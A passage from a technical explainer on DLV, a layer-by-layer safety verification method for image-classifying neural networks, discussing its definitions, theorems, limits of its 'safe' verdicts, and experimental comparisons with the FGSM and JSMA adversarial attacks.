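When k = 0, this safety property is the local robustness defined in the first section, with the region as the input set X. At a deeper layer k, it is the same property applied to the layers after k.

Definition 1 requires the network to give every image in the region the same label as x, but it doesn't require that label to be correct. A network that classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, and does the same with every other image in the region, is safe by this definition, so somebody has to check the label of x separately. The definition also covers only one image at a time. Huang and colleagues contrast it with risk, the probability of a misclassification over all the inputs the network is likely to receive. Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, a lecture on this work, presents safety at a point as one part of a longer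 process of safety assurance. She adds that somebody still has to decide how wide the region should be, which distance to measure it with, and which perturbations are acceptable.

People can judge these matters for images, at least roughly, though Huang and colleagues admit that an exact definition of the region is difficult, if not impossible. Human judgement helps much less with activations. Their Assumption 1 relies, in every layer, on what a human observer believes should belong to the same class. But the first layer of their classifier for handwritten digits has 21,632 neurons, and no one can look at that many activations and say whether they still represent a seven. In practice, DLV computes the hidden regions itself.

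### Manipulations and the boxes they span

A manipulation δ turns one activation into another by changing some or all of its values. The motivating examples are changes to real pictures caused by scratches, bad camera angles, weather or lighting.

DLV represents each manipulation as a box. For an activation α and its manipulated version δ(α), the box rec(α, δ(α)) contains every β whose coordinates all lie between the corresponding coordinates of α and δ(α). The box can contain far more points than the change itself passes through. If the light improves and all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit brighten together by ten grey levels, one level at a time, the picture passes through eleven images, counting the first and the last. The box between those two contains 11⁷⁸⁴ images, because each pixel can take any of the eleven values independently of the others.

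Under Definition 2, a set V(α) of manipulations is valid at α if α is an interior point of the union of their boxes, so that a small enough move from α in any direction stays inside one of them. With a single input, a valid set needs a step up and a step down (at an end of the input range, only the step that stays in the range). With two inputs, Huang and colleagues draw four diagonal steps, whose rectangles meet at α. If one rectangle were missing, α would lie on the edge of the union, and a small move into the missing quarter would leave it.

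In n dimensions there are 2ⁿ such quarters, and a box fills one only if its manipulation changes all n values. A valid set therefore needs at least 2ⁿ manipulations, or about 10²³⁶ for 784 pixels. No computer can try them all, so DLV works with only some of the dimensions.

### Minimal manipulations

Running the network at α and at δ(α) gives the class at two opposite corners of a box. To learn anything about the inside, one needs a further condition, which Definition 3 supplies. A manipulation δ is minimal at α if there is no activation β in the box such that one manipulation leads from α to β, another leads from β to δ(α), and

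c(β) ≠ c(α) and c(β) ≠ c(δ(α)).

The class may change across a minimal step. The condition excludes only a class that occurs inside the box but at neither of the two corners. If both corners have the same class, then every point in the box has it too, so two runs of the network determine the class of infinitely many points.

This works only if the definition allows arbitrarily fine manipulations, even if the search never uses them. If every manipulation were a step of one fixed length, none would lead to a point inside the box, and every step would count as minimal, however long it was.

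To illustrate the condition, suppose the network in the one-input example assigns class B where f(x) is at least 0.05 and class A elsewhere. Class B then occupies the interval [0.45, 0.55], around the peak of the function's single bump. The input to verify is x = 0, and the region is the whole range [0, 1]. The network assigns class A to both ends of a single step from 0 to 1, since f(0) = f(1) = 0. But this step is not minimal, because a finer manipulation leads from 0 to 0.5, where the class is B, and another leads from there to 1.

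Steps of length 0.1 or less are always minimal in this network. A step with class A at both ends and class B somewhere between must span the whole interval [0.45, 0.55], so it must be longer than 0.1. For the same reason, a grid that spans the range with a spacing of at most 0.1 must have a point in the interval. Longer steps can be minimal in some places and not in others. The step from 0 to 0.5 starts in class A, ends in class B and passes through no other class, so it is minimal although it covers half the range.

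Trying finer and finer grids is therefore an unreliable way to reach minimality. Dividing the range into two equal steps finds class B, because 0.5 is a grid point, but dividing it into three, five, seven or nine steps misses it. With nine steps, the nearest grid points are 4/9 ≈ 0.444 and 5/9 ≈ 0.556, both just outside the interval. Every division into ten or more steps finds class B. Refining the grid from two steps to nine would thus replace a right answer with a wrong one. Repeated halving avoids this problem, because each new grid keeps all the points of the old one, but the user still doesn't know when to stop.

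### Ladders and zero variation

A region is usually larger than one box, so the search has to take many steps. A ladder is a finite sequence of activations in the region,

β₀ = αₖ(x), β₁, β₂, …, βⱼ,

in which every member after the first results from applying a valid manipulation to the one before. It stops when the next step would leave the region. Definition 4 counts the class changes along each ladder and takes the largest count over a set L of ladders:

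variation of ηₖ = the supremum, over all ladders in L, of the number of t with c(βₜ) ≠ c(βₜ₊₁).

Huang and colleagues adapted this from total variation in mathematical analysis, which adds up all the rises and falls of a function. Here, each change of class along a ladder adds 1. The region has zero variation if the count is 0 on every ladder. Since all ladders start at αₖ(x), every activation on every ladder then has the same class as x.

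In the one-input example, the ladder from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 has five points in class A, then one in class B, then five more in class A, so its variation is 2. With steps of 0.2, all six points are in class A, so the variation is 0.

Zero variation means little if the ladders are few or badly placed, and so the set L has to meet two requirements:

- L is complete if the search never skips an option. Take any ladder in L, any activation on it and any manipulation that is valid there. Then L must contain a ladder that is identical up to that activation and continues with that manipulation. The ladders of a complete set form a tree that has αₖ(x) as its root and branches, at every node, into all valid manipulations.
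- L is covering if the boxes fill the region. Every point of ηₖ must lie in a box that some valid manipulation spans from an activation on some ladder. The last activation of each ladder does not count for this purpose.

Most programs that look for adversarial examples do not search in this way. A typical gradient-based attack computes a direction in which the classifier's error grows quickly and moves the image that way. Repeating this step produces a single ladder without branches, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, does not cover the region. They say the same of evolutionary searches that mutate a population of images, because each image still follows a single path. Such attacks may find a misclassification quickly, but if they find none, the rest of the region remains unexplored.

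Under Definition 5, the network is safe for x with respect to the region ηₖ and the manipulations Δₖ, written N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, if the region has zero variation for a set of ladders that is complete and covering. A program can check this by running the network at finitely many points. Two theorems connect this form of safety to general safety, which is the property the user wants to know about.

### What the two theorems say

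General safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations (Theorem 1). If every activation in the region has the same class as x, then so does every activation on any ladder inside the region.

The theorem is more useful in reverse. If the class changes along some ladder, the region is not generally safe, and the search has found the activation where the change occurs. That activation is a counterexample if it is in the input layer. In a hidden layer, Kwiatkowska warns, it may be spurious because there may be no image in the original region that produces it, so DLV has to check separately whether such an image exists.

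Conversely, if all manipulations in Δₖ are minimal, safety with respect to manipulations implies general safety (Theorem 2). The argument starts with an arbitrary activation β in the region.

1. The ladders are covering, so β lies in the box between some activation γ on a ladder and δ(γ), for some valid manipulation δ.
2. The ladders are complete, so one of them goes from γ to δ(γ). The variation is zero, so γ and δ(γ) both have the class of x.
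3. If β had a different class, it would differ from both corners of the box, and δ would not be minimal.

So β has the class of x, and since β could have been any activation in the region, the network is generally safe.

The conclusion can fail without minimality. In the one-input example, the ladder with steps of 0.2 belongs to a complete and covering set with zero variation. The network is therefore safe at x = 0 with respect to these manipulations, although a tenth of the region belongs to class B. Huang and colleagues show the same failure in a small trained network with two inputs, which assigns nine grid points to one class although the region around them contains both classes.

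Both theorems need some care at the edge of the region. In the text of the DLV paper, the last activation of a ladder lies inside the region, but in the caption of the figure illustrating ladders, it lies outside. Suppose the region in the one-input example is [0, 0.4], where everything has class A, and the steps are 0.25 long. If the ladder continues to the first point outside, it ends at 0.5 in class B, and Theorem 1 is false. If it stops at 0.25, its boxes never reach the points between 0.25 and 0.4, so the ladders are not covering. Neither problem arises when a whole number of steps fits the region exactly, as with steps of 0.2. DLV builds its first region this way in each direction.

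DLV computes a finite part of the reachable set R, whereas the methods of the previous section compute a set that contains all of R. Those methods can raise a false alarm, because the set they compute may extend outside the safe output set Y even when R does not. DLV can instead miss unsafe outputs in the part of R it does not compute. This is why Liu and colleagues call DLV always complete, but sound only when the search tree is minimal. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, calls the method sound and complete on the assumption that images are discrete, and limits the guarantee to the region and the set of minimum manipulations that DLV explores.

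Minimality is a strong assumption. For a step with the same class at both ends, it means that every point in the box has that class, which is general safety for a smaller region. Theorem 2 thus divides one verification problem into a very large number of small ones and assumes the answers. A verifier such as Reluplex could in principle check each box, and small boxes are easier to verify because fewer ReLUs change state inside them, but DLV does not do this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and that for a network of realistic size it is generally intractable even to determine whether a given set of manipulations is minimal.

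### The argument from 256 pixel values

The DLV paper justifies working with separate points by the way computers store images. A pixel in an ordinary digital picture has a whole-number value from 0 to 255 for each colour, so the smallest possible change is one level. If only such pictures count as inputs, a step that changes one pixel by one level is automatically minimal, because no other picture lies between the pictures before and after the step.

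Even in this discrete setting, a step that changes two pixels at once may not be minimal. The values (100, 101) and (101, 100) lie between (100, 100) and (101, 101), and either could belong to another class. The search still cannot miss them if its manipulations include every single-pixel step. With unit steps in all combinations, the ladders pass through every picture in the region. The search then becomes plain enumeration, which establishes safety by checking each picture and needs no theorem about minimality. Huang and colleagues call such an exploration impractical.

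The argument changes the claim, though, because Definition 1 covers all points of a region in a space of real numbers, while enumeration covers only those with whole-number pixel values. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, notes that the outputs DLV considers depend completely on the discretised inputs. The difference does not matter in the one-input example. If x is a grey level divided by 255, the levels from 115 to 140 belong to class B, and enumeration finds them. If the bump were so narrow that class B fitted between two neighbouring levels, enumeration would report that the network is safe.

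Whether that report is acceptable depends on where the inputs come from. If a camera passes its 8-bit values straight to the network, inputs between the levels never occur, so a fault there does no harm. Such inputs do occur if software first resizes the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels without rounding the results. The distances and angles in ACAS Xu have no natural smallest step.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues raised the general objection that when DLV finds no counterexample, the result holds only if the finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite sets they come from, whereas Reluplex can guarantee that there are no irregularities between the points. For 8-bit pictures in the input layer, there is a fair answer to this objection, because the points in between are pictures that cannot exist and so need no guarantee.

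The answer doesn't carry over to hidden layers, where DLV does most of its searching. Suppose the two inputs of the two-input example are grey levels p₁ and p₂, and both ReLUs are active. The hidden values are then p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂. These are whole numbers, but changing one of them by 1 can give values that no 8-bit picture produces. For example, the picture (100, 50) has hidden values (150, 50). Raising the first hidden value by 1 gives (151, 50), which requires grey levels of 100.5 and 50.5. No 8-bit picture has these grey levels, so the search is examining an activation that is irrelevant by the discretisation argument.

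That network has weights of 1 and −1. Training produces weights that are not whole numbers, so a step of 1 also skips activations that real pictures produce. For instance, a neuron that computes 0.731p₁ − 0.284p₂ takes a different value for each of the 65,536 pairs of grey levels. These values lie in a range about 259 wide, so a step of 1 skips roughly 250 of them. With hundreds of pixels instead of two, the possible values are much closer together. Computers store activations with finite precision, so strictly speaking they are discrete too, but the usual 32-bit format has about a billion different numbers between 0 and 1.

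Huang and colleagues write that they cannot theoretically confirm that the manipulations in a layer are minimal. DLV refines the manipulations from one layer to the next, but no further than the unit step "in discrete settings". A hidden layer is not discrete in any useful sense, so the step size there has to be chosen, and Theorem 2 gives no method for choosing it.

The Oxford researchers soon stopped relying on whole-number pixel values. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, and Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, treat each input value as a real number between 0 and 1. Their guarantees rely on a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the network's output can change, which limits how much the output can vary between two grid points.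 *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this later work as showing that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee the minimality that DLV had to assume.

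## How DLV searches layer by layer

Nobody can check minimality in a network of realistic size, so Huang and colleagues partly compensate by repeating the search in successively deeper layers. Each new region must cover the previous one, and the new manipulations must be at least as fine as the old ones. A search in a deeper layer can then find class changes that the steps in a shallower layer missed.

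### Algorithm 1

The search starts in a layer l of the user's choice, which can be the input layer or a hidden one. In the current layer k, DLV does the following:

1. It finds a region ηₖ around the activation αₖ(x). If k > l, this region has to cover ηₖ₋₁ in the sense of Definition 6.
2. It finds a set of manipulations Δₖ. If k > l, these have to refine Δₖ₋₁ in the sense of Definition 7.
3. It checks whether the class stays the same along every ladder, which is the property N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x. If so, it reports that the network is safe at x with respect to ηₖ and Δₖ and goes on to layer k + 1. If not, it reports an adversarial example.

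DLV stops when it finds an adversarial example, reaches a chosen layer or runs out of time.

Finer steps are one reason to search deeper layers. Huang and colleagues also cite the view that a network gradually transforms images into a representation in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. If so, activations in deeper layers correspond more directly to the differences between classes, and a search that changes only a few of them is more likely to change the class.

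### Covering the previous region

Let fₖ be the function that layer k computes, as in the first section, and let ψₖ go the other way, from layer k back to layer k − 1. Definition 6 requires that each ηₖ consist of activations of layer k, that it contain αₖ(x), and that

ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ).

The DLV paper takes ψₖ to be the inverse of fₖ. A ReLU layer has no inverse, because it sends all negative values to zero, so ψₖ(ηₖ) has to mean the set of all activations that layer k sends into ηₖ. The last condition is then that layer k sends every point of ηₖ₋₁ to a point of ηₖ.

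As a result, general safety in a deep layer implies general safety in the layer before it. If every activation in ηₖ has the class of x, then so does every β in ηₖ₋₁, because layer k maps β to a point in ηₖ and β has the same class as that point.

In the two-input example, let x be (0.5, 0) and let the region around it be η₀ = [0, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5]. Both hidden neurons have the value 0.5 at x and range from 0 to 1.5 over η₀. DLV uses boxes centred on the activation of x, so the smallest suitable region extends 1 in each direction, giving η₁ = [−0.5, 1.5] × [−0.5, 1.5]. This box contains negative values, which a ReLU cannot output, and the corner (1.5, 1.5), which would require x₁ = 1.5, outside η₀. DLV finds such boxes by enlarging the region step by step until the condition holds, as it always does for a large enough region.

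### Refining the previous manipulations

A manipulation in layer k − 1 leads from an activation γ to δ(γ). By Definition 7, it is refinable in layer k if a sequence of valid manipulations there leads from fₖ(γ) to fₖ(δ(γ)). If this holds for every valid manipulation at every activation in ηₖ₋₁, then Δₖ is a refinement by layer of Δₖ₋₁. Theorem 3 says that in this case

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

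If the class changes along some ladder in layer k − 1, replacing each step of that ladder with the sequence in layer k that refines it gives a path that starts at αₖ(x) and passes through the images of all the ladder's activations. Two of these images have different classes, so the class also changes along the path, and the search in layer k will find the change. Therefore, if that search finds no change, there is none in layer k − 1 either. This argument only works if the path stays inside ηₖ. Definition 7 lets the path's activations lie anywhere in the layer, but the formula that DLV solves restricts them to ηₖ.

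Huang and colleagues draw the argument as a diagram of implications ending in N, η₀ ⊨ x, the general safety of the input region. Theorem 3 alone cannot prove this, because it passes on only a result about finitely many points. The argument also needs Theorem 2, but one layer with minimal manipulations would be enough. Theorem 2 would imply that this layer's region is generally safe, and Definition 6 would then imply the same for the input region.

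The chain ends in the layer where the search began. For the image classifiers, DLV started in the first or second hidden layer, so there was no η₀, and a verdict of "safe" applied to activations near αₗ(x). Turning that verdict into a claim about images would require working out which images produce activations in ηₗ.

### What DLV asks Z3

DLV passes most of these questions to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether any values make a given logical formula with arithmetic in it true. It has four uses for the solver:

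- To check a region, it asks whether layer k sends every point of ηₖ₋₁ into ηₖ.
- To check the manipulations, it asks whether, for every activation in ηₖ₋₁ and every manipulation there, a sequence of at most h manipulations in layer k reproduces the step. DLV adjusts h, the step length and the number of steps until the answer is yes.
- To search the region, it asks whether there is an activation on a ladder at which the class changes.
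- To map an activation back, it asks for an activation in the previous layer that produces it.

The formula for the manipulations is hard to solve because it combines "for every" with "there exists", while the search for a class change uses only "there exists".

None of these formulas has to describe the whole network. By contrast, Pulina and Tacchella gave their solver constraints for every neuron, and so does Reluplex. Huang and colleagues doubt that Reluplex could handle a network like their classifier for handwritten digits, which has 630,016 ReLUs by their count. The decomposition.al blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), which discusses the first version of the DLV paper, calls the layer-by-layer approach the key innovation that makes the problem tractable for a solver. Working on one layer at a time keeps the formulas small but does not reduce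 the number of points to check, so DLV also needs several shortcuts to reduce that number.

DLV is written in Python and reads networks built with Keras, a widely used library. The notes that accompany the code, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)* by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, specify Python 2.7 and Keras 1.2.2 because the tool does not work well with Keras 2.

### From a changed activation back to an image

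To find the class of a changed activation, DLV looks for an input that produces the activation and runs the whole network on that input. It searches for the input by working backwards one layer at a time, using Z3 where the layer is piecewise linear and the inverse function where the activation function is a sigmoid (a smooth, S-shaped curve). DLV could get a class by running only the remaining layers on the activation, but this would not produce an image that a person can inspect.

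The two-input example shows what can happen:

- The hidden activation (1.5, 0.5) requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, so exactly one input produces it, (1, 0.5).
- For (1.5, 0), the second ReLU is inactive, so x₁ − x₂ can be any number up to zero. All inputs on the segment from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) produce this activation. They all have the output 1.5, so DLV can use any of them.
- The activation (1.5, 1.5) requires x₁ = 1.5, but x₁ is at most 1. No permitted input produces it.

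DLV discards activations that no input produces. This is right when searching for counterexamples, since such an activation can't yield a real one. But it leaves a gap in a proof of safety, because Theorem 2 relies on knowing the class at both ends of every box.

Suppose the network assigns class B to outputs of 1.5 or more and class A to the rest. DLV starts in the hidden layer at x = (0.5, 0), whose activation is (0.5, 0.5), and takes one step of 1.2 in each direction. Each of the eight changed activations either contains the value −0.7, which a ReLU cannot output, or requires x₁ to be at least 1.1. DLV therefore discards all eight and finds no class change. Yet the region contains the activation (1, 1), which DLV would have reached with a step of 0.5. The input (1, 0) produces this activation and an output of 2, so its class is B.

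DLV can also fail to find an input that produces a changed activation, even when one exists. A max-pooling layer, common in image classifiers, divides its input into small square blocks and passes on only the largest value of each. To reverse this layer, DLV replaces the largest value in each block and keeps the others as they were for the original image. Suppose a block contains 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the changed activation requires a maximum of 3. Replacing the 5 with a 3 leaves a maximum of 4, so DLV finds no solution, even though 3, 3, 1 and 0 would work.

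### Cutting down the number of manipulations

A manipulation in DLV lowers each of d chosen neurons by a fixed step, raises it by that step or leaves it alone. That makes 3ᵈ combinations, one of which changes nothing, so there are

3ᵈ − 1

manipulations. For two neurons this is 8. For 150 neurons, the number DLV used for handwritten digits, it is about 4 × 10⁷¹.

Even 150 is a small part of that layer's 21,632 neurons. In the starting layer, DLV keeps the neurons whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they hold the most explicit information about the image and are most likely to change its class. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by derivatives computed across several layers, but that worked less well. In each later layer, for each neuron it chose before, DLV looks at the neurons that receive its value and picks the one furthest from the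 average, so the number of chosen neurons never grows.

Searching only a few chosen neurons is a reasonable way to find misclassifications, and the DLV paper reports that a dozen are often enough in networks with thousands. However, a "safe" verdict applies only to changes in those neurons. If the class changes only when any of the other 21,482 neurons in the digit classifier's first layer change, the search cannot find the misclassification in that layer.

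The next reduction comes from splitting the chosen neurons into features. A feature is meant to be a recognisable part of the image, such as the red frame of a street sign or the shape of a dog's ears. In practice, it is a small group of neurons that DLV selects, again by their distance from the average. Definition 8 requires that the groups do not overlap and together make up the whole region. For the digits, there are 30 features of 5 neurons each. Each feature has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 manipulations, for a total of 7,260.

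This saving depends on the assumption that features are independent, so that DLV can change them one after another, in any order. Suppose there are two features of one neuron each, and each neuron can go down, go up or stay. The full region then has nine grid points. Checking one feature after the other covers the starting point and two changes to each neuron, or five points in all. The four points where both neurons change remain unchecked, and the class may change at one of them. Huang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in high-dimensional spaces and expect it to hold better with depth, but they do not prove it.

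DLV's single-path search goes through the features in one fixed order, starting with the most prominent. Its multi-path search considers all orders and can find adversarial examples closer to the original image. This is some evidence that the features are not independent, since the order would make no difference if they were. Thirty features have about 2.7 × 10³² orders, far too many to try, so the tool samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the branches that have looked promising so far.

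Solving the formula for Definition 7 exactly tends to produce very small steps, which make the search take too much computation. As a last shortcut, Definition 9 therefore relaxes the refinement requirement to a precision ε. The sequence in layer k no longer has to arrive exactly at fₖ(δ(γ)), as long as this activation lies in the box between the last two members of the sequence and those two are at most ε apart.

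With this change, the argument for Theorem 3 no longer holds, because the path in layer k may skip over an activation of the other class. For instance, suppose the one-input example has an extra layer in front that passes x on unchanged, as a ReLU does for any x between 0 and 1. As before, class B occupies the interval [0.45, 0.55]. In the input layer, a step of 0.5 leads from 0 to 0.5 and finds the class change. In the next layer, steps of 0.2 lead through 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6. The point 0.5 lies in the last box, so with ε = 0.2 these steps count as a refinement. But they only reach points in class A, so the deeper search misses the class change that the shallower one found. A smaller ε makes such cases rarer, but only minimal manipulations would exclude them. DLV used ε = 0.1 for the small network described next and ε = 1 for all the image classifiers.

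### A worked example in two dimensions

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the search on the small two-input network from the previous section, which classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is above 99 per cent.

The point to verify is x = (3.59, 1.11). DLV starts in the input layer and allows one step of length 1 in each direction, which gives the region

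η₀ = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11].

The eight manipulations lead to the four corners of this square and the midpoints of its four sides. These points and x are the nine grid points. The network puts all nine in the same class, although the square contains points of both classes. So N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x holds, and DLV reports that the network is safe with respect to these manipulations.

DLV then selects neurons 17 and 19 in the first hidden layer. The new region allows neuron 17 to move by up to 3.6 from its value at x, and neuron 19 by up to 3.52. Interval arithmetic explains why these widths differ from those in the input layer. If a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b before activation, moving both inputs by at most 1 changes the result by at most |w₁| + |w₂|, and ReLU never increases a difference. So a width of 3.6 covers the input region if the absolute values of neuron 17's weights sum to at most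 3.6.

In this layer, DLV takes steps that refine those of the input layer to within ε = 0.1. When it maps the resulting activations back to the plane, one of the points falls in the other class. The property N, η₁, Δ₁ ⊨ x therefore fails, and DLV has found the class change that it missed when it checked the first nine points.

The example shows how the mechanism works, but not that the hidden layer was needed. Searching a finer grid in the input layer might have found the same change with little computation, since a spacing of 0.1 would give only 21 × 21 = 441 points.

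The example also shows a problem with moving only some of the neurons. The network's two inputs determine all 20 activations of the first hidden layer, so if DLV moved neurons 17 and 19 and held the other active neurons fixed, hardly any of the changed activations would correspond to an input. DLV did find inputs for them, so the other neurons presumably had to be free to change too. This also fits Definition 6, because moving an input usually moves every active neuron in the layer, and a box that fixes 18 of them could not cover the input region. But if only 150 of an activation's 21,632 values are specified, the images that match them may belong to different classes, and the one DLV finds does not represent the rest.

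### Deciding by points instead of by sets

By Definition 6, ηₖ contains everything that layer k can produce from ηₖ₋₁, so it over-approximates a reachable set. Because ηₖ is a box, it closely resembles the result of interval arithmetic. A forward method would carry the box through to the output layer and compare it with the safe output set Y. DLV could do the same if its regions constrained every neuron. If the lowest score of x's class in ηₙ were then higher than the highest score of any other class, every input in η₀ would have the class of x, without assuming that any manipulation is minimal.

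DLV uses the regions only to decide where to search, and bases its verdict on the classes of individual points. In the two-input example, interval arithmetic gave the range [0, 4], which neither proved nor refuted y ≤ 2.5 or y ≤ 1.5. A search from (0, 0) with steps of length 1 runs the network on nine points and refutes y ≤ 1.5 at (1, 1), where the output is 2. The bound y ≤ 2.5 is true, and the search finds no counterexample to it, but the nine outputs alone do not prove it.

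Liu and colleagues list DLV among the methods that combine search with reachability. Unlike the original, their implementation is sound without the assumption of minimality, but it is not complete.

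## What DLV found, and what its verdict "safe" proves

In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested DLV on classifiers for four standard image datasets, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. DLV found many misclassified images and reported some others safe. The "safe" verdicts are much harder to interpret than the misclassified images, which are easy to check.

### The image experiments

The MNIST classifier for handwritten digits has 12 layers and 600,810 parameters (weights and biases), and is more than 99 per cent accurate. DLV started in the first hidden layer, where it could change up to 150 of the 21,632 neurons, each by 1 in either direction. For most images it found a class change by changing at most 100 neurons, and for some fewer than 30. This took up to several minutes per image, compared with half an hour to train the whole network. Huang and colleagues also ran DLV with a limit of 40 neurons.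 In each of these runs, it worked through every layer to the output without finding a class change, and reported "safe".

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 1,250,858 parameters, and DLV could change up to 500 neurons in the first hidden layer. DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find a misclassification. For one photograph, Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 25 neurons in steps of 20. DLV found no class change with limits up to 125, but at 145 it produced a picture that the network classified as a truck. They acknowledge that people can see the changes in the CIFAR-10 pictures.

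The largest network was VGG16, which has 138,357,544 parameters and sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. DLV started in the second layer, which has 3,211,264 neurons, and could change up to 20,000 of them. Changing 6,346 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer, made VGG16 classify a street sign as a "bird house". Other misclassifications were less dramatic, such as a boxer classified as another dog breed, the Rhodesian ridgeback. For a different street sign, DLV found no class change within the limit of 20,000 neurons and reported the image safe. Huang and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that a class change would take more complex manipulations involving more neurons.

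On German traffic signs, in 43 classes, DLV used the multi-path search with up to 1,000 neurons. The network originally classified one stop sign correctly with a confidence of 1.0. After about 20 minutes, DLV had altered the image so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. DLV took only seconds to alter a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99. It also altered a "go right" sign so that the network classified it as "go straight".

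### DLV against two attacks

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two programs that only look for misclassifications and never report that an image is safe. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) changes all pixels at once by a small amount ε, using a linear approximation of the network's error to determine whether to raise or lower each one.

JSMA (Jacobian saliency map algorithm), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker chooses a target class t, and JSMA computes the Jacobian, which is the matrix of all partial derivatives ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ. These give the rate at which the score of class j changes with pixel i. Brightening a pixel helps the attacker if it raises the score of t and lowers the total of the other scores. JSMA therefore assigns pixel i the saliency

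S(i) = (∂yₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if the derivative of yₜ is positive and the sum is negative, and zero otherwise. It changes the pixels with the highest saliency, computes the derivatives again at the new image, and repeats this until the network outputs t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. DLV, by contrast, chooses neurons by their activations and uses no derivatives.

One experiment compared FGSM, JSMA and DLV on a single randomly chosen image of a 7. FGSM needed ε = 0.4 to make the network misclassify the image, as a 9. JSMA altered the image so that the network classified it as a 3. DLV, using multi-path search in the input layer, found a different image that was also classified as a 3 but was closer to the original. Huang and colleagues note that DLV may take longer than JSMA because it explores many paths.

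They measure closeness by L¹ distance, which adds up the sizes of all pixel changes, and L² distance, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The reported values of both seem to be averages over the pixels. With ε = 0.1, for instance, FGSM changes most of the 784 pixels by 0.1, so the published L¹ distance of 0.06 makes sense only as the mean change per pixel. On this scale, JSMA's 3 has an L¹ distance of 0.03 and an L² distance of 0.17, and DLV's has 0.02 and 0.14. If every changed pixel went from black to white or from white to black, DLV changed about 15 pixels and JSMA about 23.

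For the larger comparison they took 500 random MNIST images and ran DLV's single-path search from the first hidden layer:

| Method and setting | Images with a misclassification found | Average L² distance | Average L¹ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
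| DLV, up to 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

(In the experiment with the 7, θ was the size of the change to a pixel and ε limited the share of pixels that JSMA could change. Here the paper lists θ = 0.1 and 0.4 with ε = 1.0, so the two letters may have changed places.)

The average distances include only the images for which the method succeeded. When the success rate is low, these are the images that are easiest to misclassify, so distances should be compared only between methods with similar success rates. Where all three methods succeed on at least 97 per cent of the images, JSMA has by far the smallest distances, followed by DLV. DLV's L¹ distance of 0.09 is equivalent to turning about 70 of the 784 pixels from black to white. At middling success rates, FGSM with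 ε = 0.2 has a smaller L² distance than DLV with 150 neurons, but a larger L¹ distance.

FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes but tried all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the two similar in speed. They add that the smallest change isn't always the most useful to an attacker, because a misclassified image close to the original may be less likely to fool a different network.

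As an attack, DLV was competitive with the methods of its time but did not beat JSMA on average. The case for treating it as more than an attack depends on what can be concluded when it finds no adversarial example.

### Two opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Huang and colleagues call DLV's layer-by-layer analysis sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. Liu and colleagues write that the original DLV is always complete, and sound if the search tree is minimal. These descriptions appear to contradict each other because they make different properties conditional.

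The two accounts agree but use the words differently. Huang and colleagues describe a search for misclassifications, so "sound" naturally means that the misclassifications it reports are real, and "complete" that it finds one whenever one exists. Their theorems support this reading, since minimality appears only in Theorem 2, where a search that finds no class changes implies that the whole region is safe. Liu and colleagues describe a verifier, whose main product is the answer "holds", so for them "sound" means that this answer is always true.

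| Question about DLV | Answer | Term in Huang and colleagues | Term in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it reports a misclassification, is there one? | yes | sound | complete (in part) |
| If it reports "safe", is every point in the region safe? | only if the manipulations are minimal | complete under minimality | sound under minimality |

In the one-input example, a search from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 reports "safe" although class B occupies the interval [0.45, 0.55]. Huang and colleagues would call this search incomplete because it missed a misclassification, while Liu and colleagues would call it unsound because it reported that a false property holds.

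The table includes the words "in part" because completeness, as Liu and colleagues define it, also rules out the answer "unknown". DLV meets this requirement by reporting "safe" whenever its search ends without finding a class change. A more cautious tool would return "unknown" unless it had established that the manipulations were minimal, which would make it sound but incomplete.

The ambiguity can mislead users about false "safe" verdicts, the more dangerous error. Someone who knows the terms from Liu and colleagues and reads in the DLV paper that the method is sound will conclude that its "safe" verdicts are reliable without further conditions. Huang and colleagues do not claim this. They do say in their introduction that, unlike earlier methods, the framework "can guarantee that a misclassification is found if it exists", but this guarantee also depends on minimality.

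### Whether the experiments meet the conditions

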